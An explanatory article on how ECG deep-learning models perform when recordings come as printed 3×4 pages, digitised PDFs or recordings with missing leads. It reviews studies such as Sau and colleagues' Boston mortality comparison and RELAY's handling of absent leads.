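# How ECG deep-learning models cope with changed lead layouts, sampling rates and missing segments across hospitals

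## How an ECG reaches a model, and what each format leaves out

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. It is the most common diagnostic test in cardiology, according to *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of the American Heart Association and two other cardiology societies. Researchers now train deep neural networks on large collections of ECGs. Given one recording, a network returns a score for each condition it was trained to detect, such as atrial fibrillation or a heart attack. Some networks also estimate things that doctors don't read from an ECG, such as the patient's risk of death.

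Most of these networks learned from digital files of complete recordings, but many of the world's ECGs are not stored that way. Hospitals and clinics record 100 to 300 million ECGs a year, and billions probably exist on paper, particularly in the Global South, according to *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images*, the description of a 2024 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological data. Sau, Zeidaabadi and colleagues (2024) write in *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches* that most clinical facilities worldwide store their ECGs as images. A model for these facilities has to work from an image or from the signal that software can recover from it, and both contain less information than the ECG machine measured.

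### What the leads record

A 12-lead ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. Each lead is a trace of the voltage difference between one electrode and either another electrode or the average of several, so it records the heart's electrical activity along its own direction. Leads I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF come from the limb electrodes, and V1 to V6 come from the chest electrodes.

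Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes, starting with the P wave, a low bump that reflects the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. Empendium's *Standard Electrocardiography*, a textbook chapter, lists upright P waves in leads I and II as a feature of the heart's normal rhythm. Activation then spreads through the ventricles, the large pumping chambers, and produces the QRS complex, a sharp spike that lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in a healthy adult. The trace stays nearly level during the ST segment, until the ventricles recover electrically and produce a rounder bump, the T wave.

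Some diagnoses depend on the order and spacing of these shapes. In atrial fibrillation the atria fire chaotically, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. One lead is enough to show this if the recording is long enough. At 60 beats a minute, 2.5 seconds of signal contain two or three QRS complexes, and so only one or two intervals for judging regularity, while ten seconds contain about ten beats.

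Detecting a myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle behind a blocked artery, by contrast depends more on which leads are recorded than on how long the recording lasts. The ST segment rises above the baseline in the leads that face the injured region. Lindow, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Why complicate an important task?*, give the usual criterion as a significant rise in at least two anatomically contiguous leads, meaning leads with neighbouring directions. A single clean beat may show this if those leads are present. Alimbayeva, Alimbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*, write that one lead on a wearable device is enough for heart rate and for rhythm disturbances such as atrial fibrillation, but not for infarction. A few findings need several leads recorded at the same instant. Kligfield and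 colleagues give the example of aVR and aVL, whose alignment in time helps to diagnose a block in one branch of the heart's conduction system when the patient has also had an infarction.

So a format that shortens each lead should harm rhythm diagnosis most, and one that loses whole leads should harm infarction diagnosis most.

### From digital file to photograph

In its fullest form, an ECG is a table of voltages from twelve leads over ten seconds, commonly with a sampling rate of 500 hertz (Hz), or 500 values per second for each lead. At that rate, each lead has 5,000 values and the whole recording has 60,000. Even this file has already been processed. Kligfield and colleagues describe machines that sample the electrodes at 1,000 to 15,000 values per second, filter the result, reduce it to a lower rate and often compress it for storage. Compression distorts the QRS complex more than the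 slower waves, so a stored file can differ slightly from the bedside tracing.

A PDF is a picture of a page, usually exported from the hospital's ECG software. The page has a fixed scale of 25 mm per second horizontally and 10 mm per millivolt vertically. Software can use this scale to turn the picture back into a series of voltages, a step called digitisation, but it can recover only what the page shows.

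A paper printout adds folds, fading and handwriting, and scanning it sets a new sampling rate. In *ECG-Image-Kit*, a toolbox for making synthetic ECG images, Kodthalu Shivashankara, Deepanshi and colleagues (2023) calculate this rate from the paper speed. A scan at D dots per inch gives D/1.016 values per second, whatever the original machine's rate, so 200 dots per inch gives 197 Hz. They recommend at least this resolution because a 197 Hz signal can represent frequencies up to about 98 Hz, and most of the diagnostic information in an adult's ECG lies below 100 Hz. The calculation fails for photographs because the camera's distance and angle vary, so the software has to measure the printed grid instead.

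### Layouts and lead-seconds

A page is wide enough for ten seconds of ECG (250 mm at the standard speed), but twelve rows of that length don't fit comfortably, so most machines print only a segment of each lead. Layouts are usually written as rows × columns, and *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) lists 3×4, 6×2 and 12×1 as common in clinical practice.

On a 3×4 page, the first column shows leads I, II and III, the second aVR, aVL and aVF, the third V1 to V3 and the fourth V4 to V6. Each column lasts 2.5 seconds. Kligfield and colleagues specify that the columns follow one another without a break, so the fourth column shows seconds 7.5 to 10 of the recording. The three leads within a column are synchronous, meaning they cover the same seconds, while leads in different columns are asynchronous. Below the grid there may be one to three rhythm strips, which are leads that run for the full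 ten seconds. Kodthalu Shivashankara and colleagues name II, V1, V2 and V5 as the usual choices and describe the 3×4 page with one strip as the majority format.

A 6×2 page shows the six limb leads on the left for the first 5 seconds and the six chest leads on the right for the last 5, sometimes with a strip of lead II underneath. A 12×1 page shows every lead in its own row for all 10 seconds.

A ten-second recording of twelve leads contains 120 lead-seconds of signal. A 3×4 page shows 2.5 seconds of each lead, or 30 lead-seconds in total. A ten-second strip of lead II adds only 7.5 more, because the grid already includes 2.5 seconds of that lead.

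| Layout | Lead-seconds on the page | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 | 30 | 25% |
| 3×4 with lead II strip | 37.5 | 31% |
| 3×4 with lead II and V1 strips | 45 | 37.5% |
| 3×4 with three strips | 52.5 | 44% |
| 6×2 | 60 | 50% |
| 6×2 with lead II strip | 65 | 54% |
| 12×1 | 120 | 100% |

Traces can overlap on the complete 12×1 page. Twelve rows on a landscape A4 sheet leave at most 17.5 mm for each, or 1.75 millivolts, so a taller QRS complex runs into the next trace. A page with four rows has three times the space for each row.

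The order of the leads also matters. Swedish hospitals, and some in Finland, Japan and Italy, print the limb leads in the Cabrera sequence (aVL, I, −aVR, II, aVF, III). Lindow and colleagues favour it because it puts anatomically neighbouring leads side by side. Software built for the usual order would mislabel most of the limb leads and read aVR upside down. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* guards against such errors by locating the printed lead names and matching their positions to a list of known layouts.

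### Recovering the limb leads

The twelve leads contain only eight independent signals. Each chest lead is a measurement of its own, and Kligfield and colleagues note that nobody can calculate one precisely from the rest of the ECG. The six limb leads, by contrast, all derive from three electrodes and hence from two voltage differences. Given I and II, the other four follow at every instant:

- aVL, which points to the left arm, is I − II/2
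- aVF, which points to the left leg, is II − I/2
- aVR, which points to the right arm, is −(I + II)/2
- III, which runs from the left arm to the left leg, is II − I

The relations also run backwards. Subtracting aVR from aVL leaves I − II/2 + I/2 + II/2, which is (3/2) I. Subtracting aVR from aVF leaves II − I/2 + I/2 + II/2, which is (3/2) II. Therefore

I = (2/3)(aVL − aVR) and II = (2/3)(aVF − aVR).

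Because any two limb leads determine the other four, a clean 3×4 printout yields all six limb leads for the first 5 seconds, although it prints each for only 2.5. The first column shows I, II and III for seconds 0 to 2.5, from which aVR, aVL and aVF can be calculated. The second column shows aVR, aVL and aVF for seconds 2.5 to 5, from which I, II and III can be calculated. This raises the recoverable signal from 30 lead-seconds to 45, or 37.5% of the full recording. With a lead II strip, it rises from 37.5 lead-seconds to 50, or 42%. A 6×2 page gains nothing because it already prints all six limb leads for the same 5 seconds. After the fifth second, the strip doesn't help to rebuild the other limb leads because that takes two leads and the strip has only one.

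Model builders, including Sau and colleagues, often drop III, aVR, aVL and aVF from the input, reasoning that they add no information. This is true of a full digital recording but not of a 3×4 page, where the second column shows only aVR, aVL and aVF. The remaining eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6) are all blank from 2.5 to 5 seconds, a quarter of the recording, unless someone first uses the formulas to fill in I and II.

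On paper ECGs, the accuracy of the algebra depends mostly on timing. Random voltage errors matter less, because if aVL and aVR carry independent errors of equal size, the error in the calculated lead I is 2√2/3, or 0.94, times as large. The standard set by Kligfield and colleagues allows at most 10 milliseconds between simultaneous leads, which is a quarter of a millimetre on paper. A digitiser that places one trace a full millimetre off shifts it by 40 milliseconds, nearly half a QRS complex, and the subtraction then produces false spikes. The formulas do not apply at all to some old printouts. Kodthalu Shivashankara and colleagues warn that older machines recorded the leads at different times, so even leads in the same column may show different heartbeats.

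### Gaps that the layout does not explain

The gaps a layout creates are predictable, but others can occur anywhere. If a chest electrode comes loose, one lead is lost. A loose arm electrode can affect nearly the whole recording, because the chest leads use the average of both arms and the left leg as their reference. On paper, tears, shadows from creases, and printed or handwritten notes can obscure the traces. Tall complexes can also overlap the row above, which is common enough that *Deep Learning-Based Digitization of Overlapping ECG Images with Open-Source Python Code* (2025) offers a digitiser for it. Even on an undamaged page, the software may fail to find the line at some points. The pipeline of Sau and colleagues fills these points by interpolation, estimating them from the values on either side.

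Researchers have borrowed the term partial blackout for the resulting pattern, in which some leads have no signal for a stretch of time while others do. *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for digitised printouts, where the leads are 2.5 or 5 seconds long depending on the layout. A 3×4 page without rhythm strips is in partial blackout throughout, with nine of the twelve leads blank at any moment.

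The effect of a blank depends on the kind of model. A waveform model takes a series of voltages as input, usually of a fixed length, so its builders fill the gaps. The simplest method is zero padding, which fills them with zeros. But zero is also a real voltage, so a padded stretch looks like a flat line. Imputation fills the gaps with estimated values instead, which introduces estimation errors.

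An image model takes a picture of the ECG as its input. It needs no digitisation and has no gaps to fill, but it learns from pages of a certain appearance, and its resolution is coarse. The image model of Sau and colleagues uses pictures 310 pixels high and 868 wide, which gives at most 87 pixels per second, while their waveform model gets 400 values per second. Zhang and colleagues object that image models tend to base their predictions on the background of the page and not on the trace. The evidence is mixed. When Sau and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced their model, the traces stood out, especially V1 and aVR, and the printed grid did not. However, their model predicts time to death, and an image model for another task may behave differently.

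### A change of format or a change of patients

The usual training set is PTB-XL, which Germany's national metrology institute released in 2020. It contains ten-second, 12-lead recordings from 1989 to 1996. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) count 51 recording sites and 11 types of device, all made by Schiller, in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. They resampled the original 400 Hz signals to 500 Hz, which adds values but no information, and also supplied a 100 Hz version. The current release (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022, same title) has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. The first had 21,837, and studies that used earlier releases report slightly different totals. Cardiologists or the ECG machines supplied the diagnoses, which label 9,514 recordings as normal and 5,469 as infarction.

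PTB-XL is unusually complete. The technical expert who checked it noted electrode problems in 0.14% of the recordings (about 30), so training on the unmodified data exposes a model to almost no missing signal. The recommended test set was also matched to the training set as closely as possible in diagnoses, age and sex. A good test score is therefore evidence only that the model works on new patients of the same kind, with ECGs in the same format.

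The score is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means the model ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. For models that cover many diagnoses, Wagner and colleagues recommend giving each diagnosis's AUROC equal weight in the average, so that common conditions do not dominate it. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it would not change if blank segments lowered every patient's score by the same amount, but a hospital that acts on scores above a fixed threshold would start to miss cases.

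Outside PTB-XL, the layout and timing of an ECG may differ, and with them the seconds each lead covers. The sampling rate and filtering may also differ, and segments may be missing through damage or failed digitisation. These format changes are unrelated to who the patients are, but a new hospital also has patients of other ages, with more or less disease, at earlier or later stages. Its doctors may also label the same tracing differently; according to PhysioNet, labelling practices vary even within a single database. The AUROC does not depend on the proportion of sick patients as such, but it does depend on which patients are sick and which are not. For example, people with some other heart disease are harder to tell from infarction patients than people with normal recordings, who are common in PTB-XL.

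External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. It comes closest to real use, but the layout, machines and patients all change at once, so a fall in AUROC cannot be attributed to any one of them. Measuring the effect of format alone requires the same heartbeats in two formats. Sau and colleagues had these for 1,163,401 ECGs from one Boston hospital, each stored as both a digital signal and a 3×4 PDF.

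## The same recordings tested as 10-second signals and as printouts

The Boston study appeared in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* in November 2024. Its ECGs came from 189,539 patients, about six each, and 34,851 of the patients (18%) died during follow-up. Sau and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the time to death from a single ECG. They used half of the patients for training, a tenth for tuning and the rest for testing, with the same split for every model. Because the test patients, their heartbeats and their dates of death were the same throughout, any difference in score has to come from the input or the network.

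### What each model received

The native signal is the digital file that the ECG machine stored. Sau and colleagues filtered it, resampled it to 400 Hz and kept eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6). That gave 4,000 values per lead, so they added 48 zeros at each end to reach the network's input length of 4,096.

The imitation printouts came from the same files, with everything that a 3×4 page leaves out set to zero. Leads I and II kept seconds 0 to 2.5, V1 to V3 kept seconds 5 to 7.5, and V4 to V6 kept seconds 7.5 to 10. All eight input leads were blank between 2.5 and 5 seconds, because the page shows aVR, aVL and aVF then and the input omits those leads. The network received 20 lead-seconds of signal instead of 80.

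The digitised signal came from the hospital's PDFs. It had the same gaps as the imitation printout, and these were again padded with zeros. All the waveform models used the same convolutional network architecture, which slides small filters along the signal and combines their outputs over many layers.

The image model, a different convolutional network, took the page in black and white as input. Sau and colleagues cropped off the three rhythm strips at the bottom because other hospitals may not print them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a 3×4 page without rhythm strips.

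### Five scores

Some patients die during follow-up, some are alive at the end, and others drop out of the records. The networks allow for this by dividing follow-up into intervals and estimating the chance of death in each one, so a patient who leaves after three years still contributes three years of information.

The score is the concordance index, or C-index. It uses only pairs of patients whose records show who died first, either because both died on known dates or because one died while the other was known to be alive. The C-index is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. It has the same scale as the AUROC, and a C-index of 0.775 means that the model ranks 775 of every 1,000 pairs correctly.

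| Model | Trained on | Tested on | C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | PDF pages | PDF pages | 0.780 (0.779–0.781) |
| Waveform | Native, 10 s | Native, 10 s | 0.775 (0.774–0.776) |
| Waveform | Imitation printout, 2.5 s per lead | Digitised, 2.5 s per lead | 0.773 (0.771–0.774) |
| Waveform | Digitised, 2.5 s per lead | Digitised, 2.5 s per lead | 0.772 (0.771–0.774) |
| Waveform | Native, 10 s | Digitised, 2.5 s per lead | 0.737 (0.736–0.738) |

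Four of the five scores lie within 0.008 of each other. The exception is the network trained on complete recordings and tested on digitised printouts. It ranks 38 fewer pairs per 1,000 correctly on printouts than on native signals, losing about 14% of its advantage over guessing.

For comparison, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* reports scores for an earlier mortality model from the same group of 0.775 in Boston and between 0.638 and 0.773 in outside cohorts. A new hospital can evidently lower the score more than a new format does. But those cohorts also differ in how easy their patients are to rank by risk. When patients are of similar age, for instance, fewer pairs have an obvious order.

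### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Replacing a native recording with a digitised printout changes four things at once. The digitiser makes errors, three quarters of the signal is lost, leads in different columns no longer cover the same seconds, and blocks of zeros fill the gaps. Any of these might explain the fall from 0.775 to 0.737.

Digitisation errors were small. The median correlation between a digitised lead and its native original was 0.98, and the average error was 0.014 millivolts, or about a seventh of a millimetre on paper. The network trained on imitation printouts had only processed clean voltages, yet it did as well on digitised signals as the network trained on digitised signals (0.773 against 0.772, P = 0.165). If digitisation had distorted anything important, the network trained on digitised signals should have had an advantage.

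The score of 0.773 on digitised printouts is only 0.002 below the score on complete native recordings, and that gap includes the combined effect of digitisation errors, missing seconds and lost simultaneity. The printouts therefore contained nearly everything this kind of network uses to rank patients by risk. The network trained on 10-second signals scored 0.036 lower on the same printouts, so most of its loss came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. A better network might extract more from the full ten seconds, and the missing signal would then lower the score by more than 0.002.

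It is less clear what was unfamiliar to the network. Sau and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns across simultaneous leads. This is plausible because a native recording shows each heartbeat in leads I and V1 at the same moment, while in the printout V1 is blank whenever lead I has signal.

But the zeros would explain the result just as well. In training, zeros appeared only in the 0.12 seconds of padding at each end. In testing, three quarters of each lead was zeros, and for 2.5 seconds every lead was flat, which in a native recording would suggest that the heart had stopped or the electrodes had come off. Filters give a constant output along a flat stretch, so the later layers may receive values far from those in training.

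Two further tests would separate the explanations. One would keep the same 2.5 seconds in every lead and set the rest to zero, which adds zeros but keeps the leads simultaneous. The other would shift complete leads against each other by a few seconds, so that they are no longer simultaneous but contain no added zeros. Sau and colleagues report neither test. They also do not report how the 10-second network scores on imitation printouts, which would have isolated the effect of digitisation on that network.

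*Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification with Minimum Description Length* (2026) studied other multichannel signals and found that the harm from shifting channels in time relative to each other depended strongly on the task and the classifier.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art for ECG Analysis through Structured State Space Models* (2022) varied the length of the window that a network processes at one time. Scores on PTB-XL peaked at windows of about 2 to 3 seconds, for two kinds of network and for both 100 Hz and 500 Hz signals. This suggests that networks gain little from relating events more than 3 seconds apart. However, the final prediction combined windows from across the recording, so the experiments don't measure how much performance drops when only 2.5 of the 10 seconds are available.

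### Training on the format of the test

Sau and colleagues conclude that developers should train waveform models on 2.5-second asynchronous input if the models may later be used on printouts. Doing so reduced performance very little in their experiment. They imitated printouts by blanking known stretches of digital files, so any group with complete recordings can do the same without paper ECGs.

In *Comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches*, a letter to the same journal, Ray (2025) also concludes that existing waveform networks can work on image archives if they are trained or retrained on asynchronous input. Retraining is an obstacle for a hospital that buys a finished model, because it requires the original recordings and outcomes.

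The experiment also covered only one layout. A network trained on 3×4 pages has learned where the gaps fall on those pages, so it would probably not transfer well to 6×2 pages. Zhang and colleagues used masked training to try to cover several layouts with one model. It is also unknown how the network trained on imitation printouts would score on complete 10-second recordings, which matters to a hospital that holds both printouts and digital recordings.

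The digitisation was also close to a best case. The PDFs came straight from MUSE, GE's ECG management system, without being printed. MUSE files can store each trace as a vector path, a list of coordinates joined by straight lines. Shie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Reconstruction of High-Fidelity Electrocardiogram Signals From Vector-Based PDF Files*, read these coordinates from 50,000 MUSE files from a hospital in Taiwan, with an average error of about 0.00026 millivolts. That is about a fiftieth of the error in Boston, where the software worked from an image of the page. The Boston images still had clean lines and no folds, shadows or camera tilt. Signals digitised from photographs of faded paper will contain larger errors, and a network trained on clean imitation printouts may perform less well on these signals.

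### Page images, Brazilian patients and fifty scans

The image model scored highest, at 0.780, although it received only 30 of the 120 lead-seconds in a full recording. Unlike the eight-lead waveform models, it had the second column of the page, which contains aVR, one of the two leads that most influenced its predictions. The waveform models could calculate aVR from leads I and II for the first 2.5 seconds, but not for the seconds in which the page shows it. This may account for part of the 0.008 gap between the image model and the digitised waveform model, though the two networks also differ in design.

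Sau and colleagues then shrank the pictures in steps, from 310 × 868 pixels down to a single pixel, and trained a new model at each size. Performance declined gradually down to 27 × 76 pixels, then dropped sharply. Ray puts the C-index at 27 × 76 at above 0.75. At that size, one pixel covers about 3.3 mm of height and at least 0.13 seconds, which is longer than a healthy QRS complex. An ST segment raised by 1 mm would move the trace by a third of a pixel. Sau and colleagues call the result relatively surprising, because such a picture loses much of the shape of the QRS complex and the T wave. They suggest that at low resolution the model relies on broader patterns.

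External validation used two Brazilian cohorts with recorded deaths. In 958,954 ECGs from 645,373 primary-care patients, the image model scored 0.767 and the native waveform model 0.762. Among 1,022 patients with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, the scores were 0.747 and 0.762, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.28).

These are outside patients, but software drew their images from the digital signals, with and without a background grid, because the original pages were unavailable. Removing the grid lowered the image model's score slightly in both cohorts. Real Brazilian printouts would differ from the Boston PDFs in many more ways, such as lead labels, line thickness and wear. The waveform model's fall to 0.737 and its recovery with matched training come from one hospital with one ECG system, and there is no corresponding Brazilian result.

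The only test on actual paper used 50 ECGs from the Boston test set, which Sau and colleagues printed in colour and scanned at 300 dots per inch. The image model scored 0.782 on the scans (95% interval 0.647 to 0.916), and the native waveform model scored 0.825 on the original files (0.728 to 0.914). They call the performance comparable because the difference was not significant (P = 0.15).

However, a P value above 0.05 doesn't show that the true difference is small, because in a small sample even a large loss will often miss significance. The C-index counts only pairs in which at least one patient died, and at the cohort's overall death rate about nine of the 50 would have died. The observed gap of 0.043 is larger than the 0.038 gap for which the mismatched waveform model was called "notably inferior" in the main experiment. The intervals are wide enough that the data are compatible with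 no loss and with a loss of 0.1. Ray's statement that rural clinics can immediately use the image model with inexpensive flatbed scanners goes well beyond this evidence, and in his own letter he asks for training data with varied paper, printers and scanners.

A claim of equivalence needs a margin fixed in advance and enough patients to show that the loss is smaller than that margin. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, a study of atrial fibrillation, set an AUROC margin of 0.02. The AUROC stayed within the margin in all five repetitions with nine or six of the twelve leads, and in four of five with two leads. But the margin covered only AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. With two leads the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.963, while the share of atrial fibrillation cases the model detected at its fixed threshold fell from 88% to about 80%.

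### Other diagnoses

Predicting mortality is probably less sensitive to recording format than some other ECG tasks. Much of what an ECG reveals about the risk of death, such as the patient's age or long-standing heart disease, affects nearly every heartbeat and several leads, so 2.5 seconds per lead repeat the same evidence many times. The results with 27 × 76 pictures show that fine detail adds little. Rhythm diagnosis, by contrast, needs many beats, and infarction diagnosis may depend on a small ST change. Sau and colleagues call for tests on other clinical tasks and lead layouts.

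*Integrating multimodal information in machine learning for classifying acute myocardial infarction* compared models trained on different lengths of ECG. The average AUROC was 89.8% with 2.5 seconds, 90.5% with 5 seconds, and 91.5% with either 7.5 or 10 seconds. Even with each model trained on its own recording length, AUROC was 1.7 points lower with 2.5 seconds than with 10, compared with a 0.2-point loss for mortality in Boston. Several beats probably help a network distinguish a small ST change from noise.

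Other studies with paired files provide little evidence about diagnosis. *Digitizing paper based ECG files to foster deep learning based analysis* (Adedinsewo, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) checked whether predictions of a weakly pumping heart agreed between digitised and native ECGs. Sau and colleagues report that performance was similar, but the comparison covered only 10 ECGs and did not include a model trained on simultaneous 10-second signals from all the leads. *ECGtizer* (2024) describes 807 ECGs from 160 patients, recorded on a different manufacturer's machine, that exist as both signal and PDF. It used the pairs to measure digitisation accuracy and ran its classification test on other recordings, from healthy volunteers.

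Pham, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the closest later comparison across many diagnoses in *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments*. They drew digital recordings from PTB-XL and two other public collections as pages, with 2.5 seconds of every lead except lead II, and converted the pages back into signals. D-BETA, a network pretrained on 10-second recordings, then classified both the original and converted signals.

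D-BETA was tested in two ways. In the zero-shot test, the network matched each ECG to written descriptions of the diagnoses without further training. In the retrained test, its inner layers stayed fixed and only a final classifier learned from labelled examples. The table gives the AUROC in percent, using the best of three digitisers in each test. The average covers six sets of labels, three of which appear in the table.

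| Labels | Zero-shot, native | Zero-shot, digitised | Retrained, native | Retrained, digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, broad diagnostic groups | 76.2 | 67.3 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| PTB-XL, wave shapes | 66.1 | 58.6 | 84.6 | 77.0 |
| PTB-XL, rhythms | 88.6 | 82.7 | 97.2 | 90.4 |
| Average of six label sets | 77.1 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 86.6 |

Retraining reduced the average loss from 8.5 points to 5.0, which fits the Boston finding that unfamiliar input causes part of the loss. The remaining loss is still far larger than the 0.2 points in Boston. Retraining a single layer may adapt a network less fully than training all of it on the new format, and digitisation was harder here. With the oldest type of digitiser, the average after retraining was only 78.4.

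The results only partly support the expectation that short leads reduce performance most on rhythm labels. After retraining, rhythm labels lost 6.8 points, about twice as many as the broad diagnostic groups, but wave-shape labels lost 7.6. In the zero-shot test, rhythm labels lost the least of all six label sets.

Pham and colleagues also trained their own model, ECG-Scan, directly on drawn pages. It averaged 90.4, only 1.2 points below D-BETA on the native 10-second signals, and on five of the six label sets it came within 2 points of D-BETA or did better. Rhythm does stand out here, with a score of 93.3 against D-BETA's 97.2, even though the page included ten seconds of lead II. ECG-Scan and D-BETA are different networks, so some of that gap may not come from the missing signal.

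## Simulated layouts and blank segments

Few hospitals hold both a digital file and a printout of the same ECG, but anyone with complete recordings can simulate the printouts, as Sau and colleagues did for some of their training data. For each layout, researchers delete whatever the page would not show, then score the model on every version of the same test recordings. Because the patients, heartbeats and diagnoses stay the same, any change in AUROC comes from the deletion and how the model handles it.

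Whoever labelled the recording had all 120 lead-seconds, and the simulated page keeps that diagnosis even when nobody could make it from the page. For example, a single premature beat at second 4 appears only in aVR, aVL and aVF on a 3×4 page without a rhythm strip, and a doctor who had only the page might label it differently or miss it. Unchanged labels are right for measuring how much the deletion worsens a model's performance relative to the complete recording, but they are a stricter test than real use, where the fair comparison is with a doctor who reads the same page. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in a paper on using hospital-trained ECG models with handheld and wearable devices, mention the unchanged labels among the limits of their simulation.

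### Filling the gaps

Zero padding is the most common way to handle missing signal. The zeros look like a flat line, and they can also distort the signal around them, because many programs rescale each lead to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a lead has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the page shows a fraction f of it. After padding, the variance over the full ten seconds is only f × σ², so dividing by its square root makes the visible stretch 1/√f times too tall. That is a factor of 2 on a 3×4 page, where f is 1/4, and 1.4 on a 6×2 page. Doctors diagnose thickened heart muscle partly from tall QRS complexes, so this error could produce false alarms. Coppola and colleagues avoid it by inserting the zeros after rescaling.

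Imputation replaces the zeros with estimates. K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) imputation finds the cases most similar to the incomplete one and averages their values at the missing points. SAITS, a neural network, learns to predict missing values from the observed ones. With both methods, the classifier receives a complete input, but it cannot distinguish estimates from measurements unless the input also marks where the gaps were.

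Other researchers leave the gaps unfilled and change the classifier instead. Some randomly blank out parts of the training data so that the network learns to handle missing signal. Others add a marker for each missing value or remove the missing parts before the network processes the input.

### Masking whole leads in training

The simplest form of random masking blanks entire leads, which stops the network from depending on any one of them. A 2021 study, *Automated Detection of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Asynchronous Electrocardiogram Signals*, trained an infarction detector this way and then tested it on chosen sets of leads to find how few were enough. The leads came from 3×4 reports, in which each column covers a different time span. Taking one lead from each column, such as I, aVR, V1 and V4, therefore gives a recording much like one a patient makes with a smartwatch, one lead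 after another. *LightX3ECG* (2022) used only leads I, II and V1 and blanked one of them with 50% probability during training. *Masked Modelling is all you need for Electrocardiogram Signals*, a conference abstract by Manimaran, Puthusserypady and colleagues, describes a classifier trained with two to six leads masked.

*TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) combined masking with pretraining that teaches the network to match each ECG with a text description based partly on its diagnoses. The masking part uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives versions of an ECG with 6 to 12 leads left. The student receives these and eight more versions with only 1 to 6 leads left, and learns to produce the same output as the teacher. A second teacher trains the student in the same way on ECGs with added noise that has one to ten times the power of the signal.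 On PTB-XL, the model came first or second among those compared, across several sets of labels and kinds of damage.

Masking helps, but it doesn't make all leads interchangeable. *Tracing the Heart's Pathways* (2025) tested a pretrained model with different sets of leads on four groups of PTB-XL labels, using a tenth of the training data. Performance usually rose with the number of leads, especially for labels that describe wave shape, and fell when V1 to V6 were all missing. This fits the expectation that losing whole leads harms diagnoses that depend on the problem's location in the heart.

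A printed 3×4 page shows part of every lead, but nine of the twelve are blank at any moment. A network trained with whole leads blanked can still rely on the others being complete and simultaneous, so this masking prepares it better for a loose electrode than for a printout.

### Zeros compared with leaving leads out

Coppola and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when whole leads are missing, if they were not trained to handle missing leads. They tested seven published foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large ECG collections for use in many tasks. They adapted each model to a range of diagnostic tasks using complete recordings, then removed leads from the test recordings. Six models need a 12-lead input, so the researchers replaced the missing leads with zeros. The seventh, ST-MEM, accepts any number of leads if it also receives their names.

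With all twelve leads, the seven models had average AUROCs between 86.0% and 89.7% over 24 sets of labels. With one or two leads, they lost between 11.9 and 34.9 points on average. Even the model with the highest 12-lead average lost 32.0 points when only lead II remained.

Missing information probably accounts for only part of a loss this large. With a single randomly chosen lead, the seven models lost an average of 27.6 points on rhythm labels and 27.1 on the rest. One lead is enough to recognise some rhythm disorders, including atrial fibrillation, so if missing information were the main cause, rhythm labels should have lost much less than the others. In a 2021 PhysioNet competition called "Will two do?", entrants trained models for a known set of leads, and their scores changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two. That was an easier test, because it covered only 30 conditions,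 all of which doctors define from the ECG. Even so, the contrast resembles the Boston result, in which a network did badly on printouts mostly because it had never trained on anything like them.

Coppola and colleagues then built RELAY, a network that works without filling in missing leads. It cuts each recorded lead into short segments and links every segment to the others in the same lead and to the segments of other leads at the same moment. A missing lead adds no segments. They pretrained RELAY on 9.2 million ECGs, using a random number of leads between one and twelve each time. Its average AUROC with all twelve leads was 88.0%, which ranked in the middle of the models compared, but it lost fewer points than any of the seven other models when leads were removed. It lost 7.7 points with two random leads and 13.0 with one, while the smallest losses among the other models were 11.9 and 19.9.

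RELAY differs from the other models in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that leaving leads out is better than filling them. Coppola and colleagues tested that separately by pretraining three versions of RELAY that differed only in their treatment of missing leads. For each version, they trained a simple classifier on complete recordings and tested it on one or two leads. The test labels were six rhythm and conduction disorders from a Brazilian dataset.

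| Change to RELAY | AUROC points lost with one or two leads |
|---|---|
| Zeros in both pretraining and testing | 5.6–6.4 |
| Zeros in pretraining only | 0.5–1.2 |
| All twelve leads in every pretraining example | 1.8–3.9 |

Most of the harm came from filling missing leads with zeros at test time. Even the version pretrained on zero-filled leads scored 4.4 to 5.8 points higher when the missing leads were left out instead. On complete recordings, the three versions differed by at most 0.2 points, so a developer who tested only on complete data would not have noticed the difference.

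Filling missing leads with zeros may harm other networks less than it harms RELAY. RELAY averages over all its segments before it classifies, so with one real lead and eleven zero-filled ones, eleven twelfths of that average comes from flat lines. A network that weights its segments could learn to discount the flat ones. Coppola and colleagues warn that the finding may not carry over to other architectures, and that repeating the experiment properly would mean pretraining each of the other models again.

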